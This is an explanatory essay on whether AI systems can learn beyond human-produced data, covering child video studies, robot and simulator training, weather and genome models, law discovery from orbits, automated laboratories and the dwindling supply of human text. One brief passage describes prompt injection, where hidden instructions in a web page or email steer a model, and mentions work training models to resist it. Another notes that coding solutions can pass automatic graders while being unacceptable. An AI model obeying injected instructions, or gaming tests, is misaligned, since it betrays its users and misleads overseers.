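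V-JEPA 2 was trained on a million hours of video, which equals the combined waking time of more than 60 four-year-olds. Cosmos was trained on the equivalent of 1,250. Neither model can do most of what one four-year-old can do in a kitchen, so a shortage of video is unlikely to be the main reason for the gap. Children also touch, drop and throw things, which gives them evidence they couldn't get by watching alone. They start with eyes and a brain shaped by evolution, and people talk to them as they grow up.

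### What head cameras have shown

Researchers have tested part of LeCun's argument by attaching cameras to children's heads. An early study, *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child* (Vong, Wang and colleagues, 2024), used 61 hours of video from one child between the ages of 6 and 25 months, about 1% of the child's waking time. The video contained 600,000 frames and 37,500 transcribed utterances, mostly from adults speaking to the child.

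Their model learned to give a frame and an utterance similar representations if they occurred together, and different ones if they did not. If people often say "ball" when a ball is in view, the model gradually links the word to the object. The team then had the model match a word to one of four pictures. With frames from the child's own videos, it was right 61.6% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. A model trained on shuffled utterances that no longer matched the frames was right 26.7% of the time. On photographs of unfamiliar objects against a white background, the original model scored only 34.7%.

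The study showed that a simple method can link some words to objects using a small part of one child's experience. *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning* (2025) extended the test to the full 500 hours of the same collection, with a separate model for each child. The results were broadly similar, but the models' accuracy varied from child to child.

In a much larger study, *Scaling cross-situational word learning on children's naturalistic experiences*, Frank, Tan and colleagues (2026) traced the difficulty to the encoder that processes pictures. They used 2,441 hours of video from 48 children and trained the encoder separately from the part of the model that links words to pictures. With an encoder trained on about 1.7 billion selected images from the internet, accuracy on photographs of familiar objects reached 81.6%. With an encoder trained only on the children's video,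 accuracy was far lower at every amount of data, though still above chance. The difference remained when the test used frames from children's video instead of photographs.

An AI model classified only about 10% of the frames as accompanied by an adult's utterance about something visible, and human ratings suggested that the true share was closer to 16%. Training on the selected 10% alone raised accuracy to 88.8%, so a small amount of data in which someone had named a visible object was more useful than ten times as much unfiltered data. The models also improved much more gradually than children, who know few of these words at one year old and then learn them quickly.

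Words are a human invention, so these studies cannot show what a system might learn about the physical world on its own. In *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 868 hours of video from 34 children and left out the language. The model receives one complete frame and 10% of another from less than half a second later, and has to predict the rest of the later frame. The first frame shows what everything looks like, so the model needs the visible parts of the later frame mainly to infer how things moved.

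The team got answers from this model without training it on labelled examples. To find the edges of a cup, for example, a program shifts one small patch of the cup in the model's input. The model predicts that the rest of the cup will move too, while the table stays still. The pixels that move together make up the object.

This model could tell which of two points was farther away more than 90% of the time. It also scored close to 100% on most parts of a test of what happens when a hand pushes, lifts or separates objects. A model trained with V-JEPA 2's method on the same children's video did not. A version trained on only 132 hours of video from one child did about as well as the full version on most tasks.

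This is good evidence that a model can learn basic facts about depth, objects and motion from a small amount of video that nobody filmed for training AI. But the test did not cover whether the model treats a hidden object as still existing, or whether it can tell a heavy object from a light one. Its predictions also blur when several outcomes are possible, and the researchers wrote the programs that extract depth and objects from the model. They suggest that evolution may have given children similar programs.

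### Robot demonstrations and robot practice

Video is abundant because people film things for their own reasons. Recordings of robots are much scarcer, since someone usually has to operate the robot. In November 2025 the company Generalist AI announced a model called GEN-0, which it said was trained on 270,000 hours of real-world manipulation, more than 4,000 times as much as V-JEPA 2-AC used. The company was adding 10,000 hours a week, which would take 250 people recording for 40 hours each without a break. It reported that performance improved predictably as the data grew, much as it does with language models.

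Robots can also learn from their own attempts. Physical Intelligence tested this with π*0.6, a model it announced in the same month. The company first trained the model on demonstrations, then let robots practise tasks such as making espresso, folding laundry and assembling boxes. People took control to correct some mistakes and labelled attempts as successes or failures. The company said that practice more than doubled the robots' hourly output on some of the hardest tasks and roughly halved the failure rate. People still chose the tasks, demonstrated them beforehand and judged the results.

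Robots also use human data indirectly, through language models. *A Comprehensive Review of Generative Physical Artificial Intelligence* (Gaba, Rana and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot told to pick up the red cup on the left side of a table. A language model interprets the command, and a model trained on images and text finds the cup. Both abilities come from human content, regardless of how the robot learned to move. Even V-JEPA 2's encoder, which learned without text, is used in *JEPA-VLA* (2026) to supply extra information about the scene to a model that follows written instructions.

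### The gap between simulators and reality

A simulator lets a robot practise faster than it could in the real world, without breaking anything. But every simulator simplifies the world, and may leave out friction, air resistance, changes in the light or the delay before a sensor reading arrives. *Developing AI Agents with Simulated Data* (Liu and David, 2026) calls this mismatch the sim-to-real gap. A robot that has learned to rely on the simulator's errors may fail as soon as it handles a real object.

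One remedy is to vary the simulator's settings at random, a technique called domain randomization. Suppose the friction between a robot's fingers and a cube is 0.5, but the simulator's designers think it is 0.4. A robot that has only practised at 0.4 may squeeze the cube with the wrong force. If friction varies between 0.2 and 0.8 during practice, the robot has to learn a grip that works across the whole range, so the designers only need to choose a range that contains the true value.

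OpenAI trained a robot hand to manipulate objects in simulation, varying the objects' size, mass and friction, and the skills transferred to a physical hand. It later used simulation to train a hand that could solve a Rubik's Cube, although with significant caveats. Developers can also make simulated images look more like real ones, or train a second program to disturb the robot during practice.

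These methods work best when the designers know what might differ. Varying friction doesn't prepare a robot for a loose cable that nobody included. Timothy Lee, a journalist, makes this point about rockets in Understanding AI's *Why I'm skeptical simulation can enable superintelligence*. Fuel can slosh in a rocket's tank and push the rocket off course. Engineers can add sloshing to a simulator once they know it matters, but by then they may know enough to fix the real rocket. Neither the design nor the simulator is likely to account for failures that nobody has thought of.

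A superintelligence might think of more of these failures than engineers do. It could also learn a simulator from video instead of writing one by hand, as Cosmos does in a limited way. But like MuZero's world model, a learned simulator would need real results to correct its mistakes.

### Self-driving cars

Self-driving cars are a good test of what simulation can achieve, because their developers have invested heavily in it. By 2021, Waymo had driven 20 million miles on public roads and 20 billion in simulation, according to company figures cited by Understanding AI. Lee calculates that the simulated distance is about 25,000 times what a typical American drives in a lifetime.

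When Lee wrote, Waymo's cars already crashed much less often than the average human driver, but they still got confused by unusual traffic, had trouble following directions from police officers and did not carry passengers on freeways without a safety driver. He argues that most of the remaining problems were hard to simulate. To predict how an officer will direct traffic, a simulator would have to model the officer's decisions as well as the officer's body. Waymo could make its simulator this good only because it had real driving data to compare it with.

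He contrasts this with chess and Go, where a program that wins a simulated game has won a real one because the rules are the same. A program that drives well in a simulated city has solved a different and probably easier problem than driving in a real one. If the simulated drivers always stop at red lights, for instance, a billion miles of practice will not teach the program to watch for drivers who don't.

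Waymo has since overcome one of the limits Lee described. In November 2025 it began taking public passengers on freeways in Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area. In February 2026 it introduced a simulator based on Genie 3, a world model from Google DeepMind. The simulator can generate scenes that Waymo's cars have rarely or never recorded, such as a tornado or an elephant on the road. Waymo said its cars had by then driven nearly 200 million miles without a human driver.

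This weakens any claim that these problems were impossible to solve, but real driving may still have been necessary. Google began the project in 2009 and took 16 years to offer the public freeway rides. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor use self-driving cars as an example of how slowly developers can iterate when mistakes are dangerous. A company has to establish that its cars are safe on a few streets before it can expand to more, and it finds new problems only after expanding.

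Checking a simulator against real data is especially slow for rare events. In the United States, about one person dies for every 80 million miles of driving. At that rate, we would expect an average of 0.25 deaths in the 20 million real miles Waymo had driven by 2021, and 2.5 in 200 million miles. Neither distance is enough to measure the death rate precisely, or to check whether a simulator produces fatal crashes as often as real roads do. Another 20 billion simulated miles would not help with that check, because they would rely on the same assumptions the check is meant to test. Developers can learn more from near misses and minor crashes, which are far more common, but they need real data to establish how often those lead to a death.

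## Learning from scientific instruments, genomes and automated laboratories

Weather satellites, telescopes and DNA sequencers record things that no person wrote or acted out, and their archives are large enough to train big models. But people built these instruments, decided what to measure, and often used their own theories to process the readings, so data that looks free of human knowledge may contain a lot of it.

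### Weather forecasts from raw observations

Most AI weather models learn from a reanalysis, which is a reconstruction of past weather on a regular grid. GraphCast, which Google DeepMind released in 2023, learned from ERA5, a reanalysis by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). To make one, a physics-based program forecasts the weather a few hours ahead, and a second program then corrects the forecast using measurements. For a single temperature, the correction is

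estimate = forecast + w · (measurement − forecast), where w = σ_f² / (σ_f² + σ_m²)

Here σ_f and σ_m are the typical errors of the forecast and the measurement. Suppose the forecast is 14°C with a typical error of 1 degree, and a thermometer reads 16°C with a typical error of 2 degrees. Then w is 0.2 and the estimate is 14.4°C, much closer to the forecast. Where no instruments are nearby, nearly all of the estimate comes from the physics program. A model that learns from ERA5 therefore learns partly from equations that people wrote.

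The dependence continues after training. *Efficient fine-tuning of 37-level GraphCast with the Canadian global deterministic analysis* (2024) notes that ERA5 becomes available only after several days. A centre forecasting tomorrow's weather therefore has to start from its own estimate of current conditions, but models like GraphCast tend to become less accurate when their input differs from their training data.

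*Aardvark weather* (2024) introduced a system that turns raw observations into forecasts without a conventional weather model. It used about a tenth of the observations available to operational systems, but its average errors were lower for several variables and forecast lengths. The paper quotes an expert who had thought at the start of the same year that such systems were "probably many years in the future". However, Aardvark still depended on a conventional model for its training, because its developers used ERA5, a dataset produced with one. Its grid points are 1.41 degrees apart, or about 157 kilometres at the equator, which is too far apart to represent a thunderstorm.

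ECMWF's GraphDOP also avoids reanalysis in training. It learns to predict later satellite and ground measurements from earlier ones. According to *Using data assimilation tools to dissect GraphDOP* (2025), it combines the measurements into an internal representation of the atmosphere. It can then predict what an instrument would record at a place that has none, given details such as the location, time and viewing angle. Its developers reported useful forecasts up to five days ahead.

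| Model | Input for a forecast | What it learned to predict | Physics program behind the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| GraphCast | A processed estimate of current weather | ERA5 | Yes |
| Aardvark Weather | Raw observations | ERA5 and weather-station readings | Yes |
| GraphDOP | Raw observations | Later observations | No |

GraphDOP is good evidence that a model can learn how a complicated physical system behaves from measurements alone. But few systems are as well measured as the atmosphere, because governments have spent decades building satellites and weather stations.

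### Genomes as records of evolution's trials

Genomes contain the results of experiments that nobody designed. A mutation that kills an organism before it reproduces rarely appears in later generations, so the DNA of living things is mostly compatible with survival and reproduction.

Evo 2, which the Arc Institute and its partners released in February 2025, learned from DNA by predicting the next base, one of its four chemical letters. The larger version has 40 billion parameters and processed 9.3 trillion bases during training, drawn from more than 128,000 genomes, including those of bacteria, plants and people. That is more bases than Olmo 3's pretraining mix had tokens, but each base carries at most 2 bits, so the total is at most 2.3 terabytes.

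Evo 2 can estimate whether a mutation is harmful without any labelled examples of harmful mutations. A program calculates

score = log p(mutated sequence) − log p(original sequence)

where p is the probability the model gives to a sequence. If the original is 1,000 times more probable than the mutated version, the score is about −6.9. A very negative score suggests that evolution has tended to remove such changes. By this method, Evo 2 did better than the other models its developers tested at identifying harmful insertions and deletions in human DNA. More specialised models did better on single-letter changes in the parts of genes that code for proteins.

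The developers also found features inside the model that matched the boundaries between coding and non-coding parts of genes, and others that matched structural elements of proteins. Nobody had labelled these during training, but biologists supplied labels afterwards to find out what the features meant.

Evo 2 performs badly where its data is missing or uninformative. For safety reasons, its developers left out viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms, and its predictions about these viruses' proteins were close to chance. What it learned from trillions of bases from other organisms did not generalize to these viruses. Gonzalo Benegas, Gökcen Eraslan and Yun Song found in 2025 that Evo 2 lagged somewhat behind methods that compare aligned genomes from different species. It had particular trouble with mutations in enhancers, stretches of DNA that increase the activity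 of genes that may be far away.

Genomes are also a poor guide to anything that evolution did not select for. A disease that begins after people have had their children may leave little trace in the genome, and no genome records how a patient responds to a new drug, so these things have to be tested. In 2025, Samuel King, Brian Hie and colleagues used versions of Evo to write complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. They tested roughly 300 designs in the laboratory, and 16 produced working viruses.

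### From predicting orbits to finding a law

GraphDOP and Evo 2 make useful predictions without producing an explicit law. This is a limitation if a superintelligence needs to predict something very unlike its data, such as the behaviour of a machine nobody has built. Researchers have used planetary orbits to test whether a model that learns to predict also learns the underlying law, because they already know the law that governs them.

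Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022), in *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, recovered Newton's law of gravity from the movements of 31 bodies: the Sun, the planets and the larger moons. They trained on 30 years of data at half-hour intervals. Their method had two stages:

1. A neural network estimated the force between each pair of bodies from their relative positions and one adjustable number for each body. The program added up the forces on a body and divided by the body's number to predict its acceleration. Training adjusted the network and the numbers to match the accelerations in the data.
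2. Another program searched for a short formula that gave the same forces as the network. It tested more than 100 million candidates and preferred those that gained a lot of accuracy for little extra length.

The best candidate was

F = −G · M₁M₂ · r / |r|³

where r is the line from one body to the other. This is Newton's law, in which the force falls with the square of the distance. The adjustable numbers turned out to be the bodies' masses, with an average error of 9.1%. When the team replaced the network with the formula and estimated the masses again, the error fell to 1.6%. The formula also predicted future orbits better than the network had.

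The program started with two of Newton's three laws of motion, though not with his law of gravity. It divided the force on each body by a number for that body, which is the second law, and the team made the two forces between any pair equal and opposite, which is the third. The team also built in the assumption that the laws are the same in every place and direction. Lemos and colleagues acknowledge that they could not have found the formula without such assumptions.

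The data also depended on human physics. It came from HORIZONS, a NASA service that calculates positions with a physical model that scientists fitted to telescope, radar and spacecraft measurements. As in a reanalysis, using a theory of gravity had already removed much of the noise and filled the gaps. The experiment therefore shows that a program can find a missing law when people supply clean data and most of the surrounding theory.

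Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested a model without these built-in assumptions. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on 10 million simulated solar systems. It received the planets' positions as a sequence of tokens and learned to predict the next position. On solar systems that were not in its training data, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions.

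The team then tested whether the model had learned anything like Newton's theory by giving it a few examples of a new task, predicting the force on a planet. A model that already represented the masses and distances in a useful way should need only a few examples. But after training on 1% of the true forces in our solar system, the team's model predicted the others poorly.

Vafa and colleagues also trained the model on forces from 10,000 solar systems and looked for a formula that fit its predictions. They found a different formula for each of five samples. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 · m₁)), which does not include distance. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities led to Newton's law every time.

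This comparison was somewhat unfair to the transformer. A planet's path around a much heavier sun barely depends on the planet's own mass, so the transformer had little chance to learn the masses from orbits. Lemos and colleagues had the same problem, since their mass estimates were worst for bodies that hardly affected others, such as Mercury and Venus. But this does not explain why three of the five formulas left out distance, which the transformer could have calculated from the positions.

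A similar test with the board game Othello suggests what the transformer may have been doing. Models that had learned to predict moves often reconstructed the board incorrectly when asked, but their version usually allowed the same legal moves as the real one. Training had rewarded them only for information that helped predict the next move.

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) found that the failure on orbits was partly due to how the earlier team had set up the model. That team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, each about 2 million kilometres wide, and treated every bin as a separate token. The model therefore started training with no information about which bins were neighbours, and it never fully learned how they fitted together.

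Liu and colleagues gave their transformer ordinary numbers instead. They also added noise to the past positions during training to make the model less sensitive to its own small errors. Then they varied how many past positions it could use, and measured how accurately they could read the gravitational force and the shape of the planet's elliptical orbit from the model's internal activity. They scored this accuracy on a scale where 1 is perfect.

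| Past positions available | Gravitational force | Shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | About 0.9 |
| 100 | About 0.9 | 0.998 |

With only two past positions, the model cannot identify the whole ellipse from the data. It can instead estimate the next position as

r₃ ≈ 2r₂ − r₁ − (GM · r₂ / |r₂|³) · Δt²

The last term is the effect of gravity during one time step, so the model has to represent something like Newton's force. With 100 positions, it can fit an ellipse to the points and continue the curve, much as Kepler did.

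The model that fitted ellipses made better predictions, because using many points reduces the effect of noise. A developer who cared only about prediction error would therefore choose it, even though it had no clear representation of force. According to the If Anyone Builds It website, an AI trained to predict Brahe's journal would have every reason to develop insights he lacked. That argument works for Kepler's ellipses, but prediction alone might never reward the step from Kepler to Newton. An ellipse doesn't help predict the path of a spacecraft that fires its engine, whereas Newton's law covers both the spacecraft and the planets.

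Liu and colleagues also relied on already knowing Newton's theory. They tried limiting the model to two past positions because the theory needs only two, and they searched the model's activity for a force because Newton had already defined it. A superintelligence could try many such restrictions on its own models and keep those that led to simple rules. So these experiments suggest that it would need to search for laws deliberately instead of just becoming very good at prediction, but they don't show that it would need human help.

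### The Einstein test

At a summit in India in February 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a much harder test, in which an AI trained only on knowledge from before 1911 would try to come up with general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. According to Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* (2026), he considers this a test of true artificial general intelligence. *The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues, 2026) proposes testing more generally whether AI could rediscover known scientific breakthroughs.

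A system that passed would still have relied on human records, even though it went beyond them. By 1911, Einstein had already published his starting idea, which linked gravity with acceleration. Mathematicians had developed the geometry of curved spaces, and astronomers had measured an unexplained shift in Mercury's orbit. The AI could read about all of this, unlike the imaginary reasoner with three frames of a falling apple.

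*LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026) argues that current language models lack the ability this test requires. They are good at finding patterns in data and are quickly getting better at formal proof, but Zahavy says they have no mechanism for proposing a new explanation. His example is general relativity, because few observations pointed to it. A model that learns by compressing data would gain very little compression by adopting a new theory of gravity to account for an unexplained shift in Mercury's orbit of 43 arcseconds a century.

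The argument is weaker for a system that can look for contradictions between theories. Einstein was trying to reconcile gravity with special relativity, his earlier theory of space and time, and he could check by calculation whether a proposal met several of his requirements. A system with no mechanism for sudden insight might still find general relativity by proposing and rejecting a huge number of candidates.

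The test requires a model that has never processed later texts. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) notes that asking a modern model to act as if it lived in the past does not reliably remove its later knowledge. Several teams have therefore trained models from scratch on old documents.

The largest of these is talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model that Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, trained on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1931. They mention Hassabis's question, but talkie cannot be used to test it because its training texts include 15 years of work on general relativity. TypewriterLM, a smaller model, has a suitable cutoff: Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained it on 54 billion tokens written between 1700 and 1913. It scored 27.9% on a set of difficult school science questions, most of which have four possible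 answers, so random guessing would score about 25%. If a model this weak failed to find general relativity, we would learn almost nothing about a superintelligence.

There may not be enough old text to train a much better model by current methods. Olmo 3's pretraining mix had about 109 times as many tokens as TypewriterLM's. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, which they expect would be enough to match the original ChatGPT. Old text is also lower in quality because software has to transcribe it from scanned pages. In Levine and colleagues' experiments, models trained on these transcriptions learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions. Simple cleaning raised this to 70%.

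Even a successful result would be hard to trust, since a single modern footnote in the training data could reveal the answer. Despite filtering, talkie still contains information about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War. Its developers also used Claude models to judge and improve its conversation. Luo and colleagues took more care to keep out modern knowledge, limiting TypewriterLM's example responses to words from the historical source text and a short list of common words. However, Claude still wrote the instructions for the first set of examples.

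Models trained only on old text have provided a little evidence that a model can go beyond its training data. Levine and colleagues showed them example programs in Python, a language from the 1990s, and then gave them new programming problems. One problem included a function that encoded a message by shifting each letter forward five places, and the model had to write a function to decode it. The model copied the code and changed a plus sign to a minus, which the team thinks suggests that it understood the idea of an inverse. All the correct solutions were single lines or small changes to the examples, far simpler than discovering general relativity.

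### Automated laboratories

A theory that fits old data may still be wrong, and a system that depends on people to test it will learn only as fast as they can work. Automated laboratories try to remove this delay by connecting a program that chooses experiments to robots that do them. A well-known example is the A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, which makes inorganic powders. Its process is a closed loop:

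1. **Propose.** A program chooses a recipe for a target material, including the starting powders and the temperature.
2. **Run.** Robots weigh and mix the powders, then heat them in a furnace.
3. **Measure.** The robots grind the product and place it in an X-ray machine. Another program compares the pattern of scattered X-rays with the expected patterns, and estimates how much of the target is present.
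4. **Update.** If less than half of the product is the target, the program uses the result to choose a better recipe.

Nathan Szymanski, Gerbrand Ceder and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2023 that the A-Lab had made 41 new materials out of 58 targets in 17 days. It tried 355 recipes, or about 21 a day, and 37% of them produced their target. The lab made six of the 41 materials by learning from failed attempts, and the other 35 from initial recipes proposed by a model trained on published papers.

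Josh Leeman, Leslie Schoop, Robert Palgrave and colleagues disputed these claims in 2024 and concluded that the A-Lab had not discovered any new materials. They found errors in the X-ray analysis and argued that about two thirds of the materials were probably already known in a disordered form. In an ordered crystal, two metals might alternate in a regular pattern, while in a disordered one they occupy the same positions at random. The calculations that produced the targets assumed ordered crystals, and the two forms can have very similar X-ray patterns. Ceder accepted that people could do a more careful analysis, but said the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could do.

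The conclusions could be wrong even if the X-ray machine worked properly, because the program that interpreted its measurements did not account for an important alternative. This is a serious problem in a closed loop, where each experiment depends on the interpretation of the last one. A system that mistakes a known material for a new one may learn something false from the result.

People built and maintained the laboratory, supplied the powders and wrote the papers that the recipes came from. The target materials came from databases of materials calculated using physics that people had worked out.

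More recent systems give a general language model a larger role. In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that GPT-5 designed experiments for Ginkgo's automated laboratory to reduce the cost of making a protein outside living cells. The laboratory tested more than 36,000 mixtures in six rounds, and the cost fell to 40% below that of the previous best method. The reward was based on the measured amount of protein, which is easier to interpret than whether a material is new. But the result was for one protein, and people chose the goal.

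Some companies want to use such laboratories to train models. Periodic Labs, which former OpenAI and Google DeepMind researchers launched in 2025 with $300 million, says that a single experiment can produce gigabytes of data that exist nowhere else. Lila Sciences is building automated laboratories and says its aim is "scientific superintelligence". As with video, the amount of data matters less than its content, including how many different conditions the laboratory tested and how well those tests distinguish between theories.

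### What would still take time

A superintelligence could need fewer experiments if it chose them better. Suppose a material melts at one of 1,024 possible temperatures, and each test reveals only whether a sample has melted at a chosen temperature. Testing every temperature would take about a thousand samples, but testing the middle of the remaining range each time would take ten. No strategy can guarantee fewer, because in the worst case each test rules out at most half of the remaining possibilities.

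If every test took a day, this would take ten days with one furnace. With 31 furnaces, the system could divide the range into 32 parts each day and finish in two days. With 1,023 furnaces, it could finish in one day. Beyond that, more furnaces wouldn't help, and more intelligence would help only if the system could predict the melting point well enough to skip the test, or invent a quicker one.

Researchers can sometimes choose a quicker experiment. Some bacteria divide every 20 minutes, whereas laboratory mice live for two or three years, so a biologist may be able to test an idea on bacteria first. Heat also speeds up most chemical reactions. The A-Lab failed to make 17 materials, mainly because of slow reactions, which affected 11 of them. Higher temperatures or longer heating might help with some of those 11.

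These shortcuts can also give the wrong answer. A plastic that fails after a month in a hot oven may fail in a different way after 20 years at room temperature. A chemical in the blood might appear to predict how long a treatment will extend people's lives, but somebody has to check the prediction against how long people actually live. Existing medical records could save decades of waiting for results on treatments that people have already used, but they contain no information about the long-term effects of a new one.

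New instruments also take time to build. LIGO is a pair of observatories in the United States with arms 4 kilometres long. Construction began in 1994, and the observatories first detected gravitational waves in 2015. A superintelligence could probably have avoided some of the redesigns and delays, but it would still have needed to pour concrete, weld the vacuum tubes and pump out the air, at first using factories and machines that people had made.

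Some measurements also have to wait for natural events. General relativity predicts that the Sun's gravity bends light from distant stars, but early twentieth-century astronomers could measure this only during a total eclipse. Rain prevented an attempt in Brazil in 1912, and the outbreak of war prevented another in Russia in 1914. British astronomers succeeded in May 1919. A system that had worked out general relativity in 1911 could have checked it immediately against existing measurements of Mercury's orbit, but would have had to wait for an eclipse to test its prediction about starlight.

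## What developers depend on today and what forecasters infer from it

Most AI developers have relied on the huge amount of text that people had already written, so they have not had to collect data through their own observations or experiments. They may soon run short of new text, and they now spend billions of dollars a year on other training material, much of which experts make by hand. Forecasters disagree about whether a superintelligence would share this dependence on people or quickly overcome it.

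### The stock of human text

Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, last estimated the usable stock of public human text in June 2024. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) puts it at about 300 trillion tokens, roughly 50 times the size of Olmo 3's pretraining mix. Epoch AI's summary gives a 90% confidence interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion tokens.

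The team began with the size of the web. According to Live Science's *AI models could devour all of the internet’s written knowledge by 2026*, they used Google's index to estimate that there were 250 billion pages, each with about 7,000 bytes of text:

250 × 10⁹ × 7,000 = 1.75 × 10¹⁵ bytes

At about four bytes per token, this comes to roughly 440 trillion tokens. The table shows the estimates from *Will we run out of data?*, with pictures and video converted into an equivalent number of text tokens.

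| Source | Median estimate (trillions of tokens) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 130 | 100 to 260 |
| Web pages in search indexes | 510 | 130 to 2,100 |
| Whole web | 3,100 | 1,900 to 5,200 |
| Images | 300 | None given |
| Video | 1,350 | None given |

To reach the figure of 300 trillion, the team left out text that was too poor to be useful, then allowed for models learning from the same text more than once. For example, if a fifth of the indexed web were good enough, and repetition tripled its effective size, the stock would be 510 trillion × 0.2 × 3 = 306 trillion tokens.

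Villalobos and colleagues projected the growth of datasets in two ways, from past growth and from the computing power developers were likely to have. They concluded that developers would use the whole stock between 2026 and 2032 if trends continued. Developers could use it up sooner if they overtrain their models, by training a small model on far more text than would make the best use of the computation. They often do this because a small model is cheaper to run.

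A much larger stock would delay the date only modestly. Suppose a developer used 15 trillion tokens in 2024 and 2.5 times as many each year after that. It would need 300 trillion tokens after about 3.3 years and 1,000 trillion after about 4.6. A stock more than three times as large would therefore last only about 16 months longer.

The team's 2022 paper predicted a shortage of high-quality text by 2026, but that forecast was revised after researchers found better ways to reuse text, according to PBS's *AI gold rush for chatbot training data could run out*. In a shortage, developers could keep training on existing text, but they could no longer improve their models by adding much more of the same kind.

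New web pages are becoming a less reliable source of human writing. Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (2026) analysed random samples of English-language pages from Common Crawl and found significant signs of AI authorship in 10% of the pages collected in July 2026. Among pages with a publication date after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the share was 35%.

These figures are approximate. According to Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026), only 10% to 15% of pages had a publication date, and the AI share included pages that a person had written and a program had substantially edited. The detection program also wrongly flagged about 1% of .com pages collected in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, but an error rate this low cannot explain the later rise. In early 2026 the AI share was only about 1% on .edu and .gov sites and 9% on .com sites, so developers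 who choose their sources carefully can probably still find new human text.

### The market for expertise and practice

Developers increasingly pay for material that the web lacks. They buy demonstrations from specialists, as OpenAI reportedly did when it hired former investment bankers to build financial models. They also buy reinforcement-learning environments, which usually contain software, a task and a way to score the result. For example, a model might have to find a duplicate payment in a copy of an accounting program, and a script would check its answer.

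Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* puts AI companies' spending on outside data at billions of dollars a year, compared with tens of billions on computation. The companies also use their own staff and chips to produce data. Some guesses put data generation at about 20% of their computation, which would add billions more per company.

*The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) reports that Mechanize, a company that makes environments, describes each one as a week's work by one engineer to fix one observed weakness in a leading model. At that rate, 200 engineers could make about 10,000 environments in a year. If each engineer cost $10,000 a week, they would cost about $100 million in total, so the wages of ordinary engineers are unlikely to limit a company that already spends billions.

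The supply of experts may be a tighter limit. Peter McIntyre runs Trajectory Labs, which makes environments for several leading AI companies. He told Transformer that human expertise heavily limits how fast his company can build them, and warned that anyone who tries to go too fast will "just produce slop". One of its projects trains models to resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email that the model reads. The tasks have to come from people who are very good at such attacks, and few such people are available to hire.

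McIntyre sells this expertise, so he has a commercial reason to emphasise how scarce it is. But the problem he describes is plausible, because a designer who doesn't know the best attacks may build an environment that rewards a weak defence.

Models could write more of the environments themselves, as the model in Absolute Zero did with programming exercises. This works best when a program can check everything that matters. Even in coding, a solution can pass its tests and still be hard to read or cause problems elsewhere in the project. Reed cites a finding that software maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a popular coding benchmark.

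### Two companies betting against human data

David Silver left Google DeepMind to start Ineffable Intelligence, a London company that wants to build superintelligence through reinforcement learning. It raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a $5 billion valuation. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, calls this Europe's largest seed investment ever. Silver argues that language models can only recombine what people have written, and he wants agents to make discoveries by acting in simulated worlds.

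In September 2026 Ineffable confirmed that it had hired six senior people with the title of cofounder. Three of them had worked with Silver on AlphaStar, the DeepMind program that reached grandmaster level at the strategy game StarCraft II in 2019. AlphaStar is a mixed precedent for the company's plan. It began by imitating recordings of human games, and DeepMind used human strategies to guide its later practice, because an untrained program acting at random almost never finds a sensible strategy in such a complicated game. Ineffable would have to do without this help in simulations much richer than StarCraft.

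Constantin (2026) reported in *The Ineffable Intelligence cofounders who did not found it* that the company had no product. It has not published results either, so its funding and staff are evidence of investors' confidence in Silver but not of what his method can do.

Richard Sutton, Silver's co-author on the era of experience, founded a different company, Oak Lab, in Toronto in July 2026 with his former student Khurram Javed. The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab* describes its long-term goal as a trillion-parameter agent that could learn and plan as it acts while using only 20 watts, about as much as a human brain. According to The Indian Express' *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton’s new venture*, the company wants algorithms that learn continuously without storing or replaying data.

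Sutton and Javed base this plan on the big world hypothesis, which they explained on a Sequoia Capital podcast, *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*. The hypothesis is that the world is far more complex than any agent, partly because it contains many other agents. An agent can therefore never model the world completely, and has to keep adjusting an approximate model to suit its current surroundings. A simulator cannot model the world completely either, and Sutton called synthetic data "a big mistake".

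Javed gave the example of a drone that navigates by echolocation, as a bat does. Training it on synthetic data would first require an expert to work out what the echoes should be like. A drone that learned from its own flights could skip this step. Javed still thinks agents should practise in simulators, but in ones they have learned from experience and can correct when a prediction fails.

The hypothesis is a good reason to keep correcting a simulator, but simulators can still be useful. Pilots learn a lot from flight simulators, which leave out nearly everything in the world. The two companies could both be partly right if agents can learn general skills in simulated worlds and then adapt to the real one. Sutton and Javed would also allow an agent to start with human knowledge. They object to language models mainly because the models stop changing once people begin to use them.

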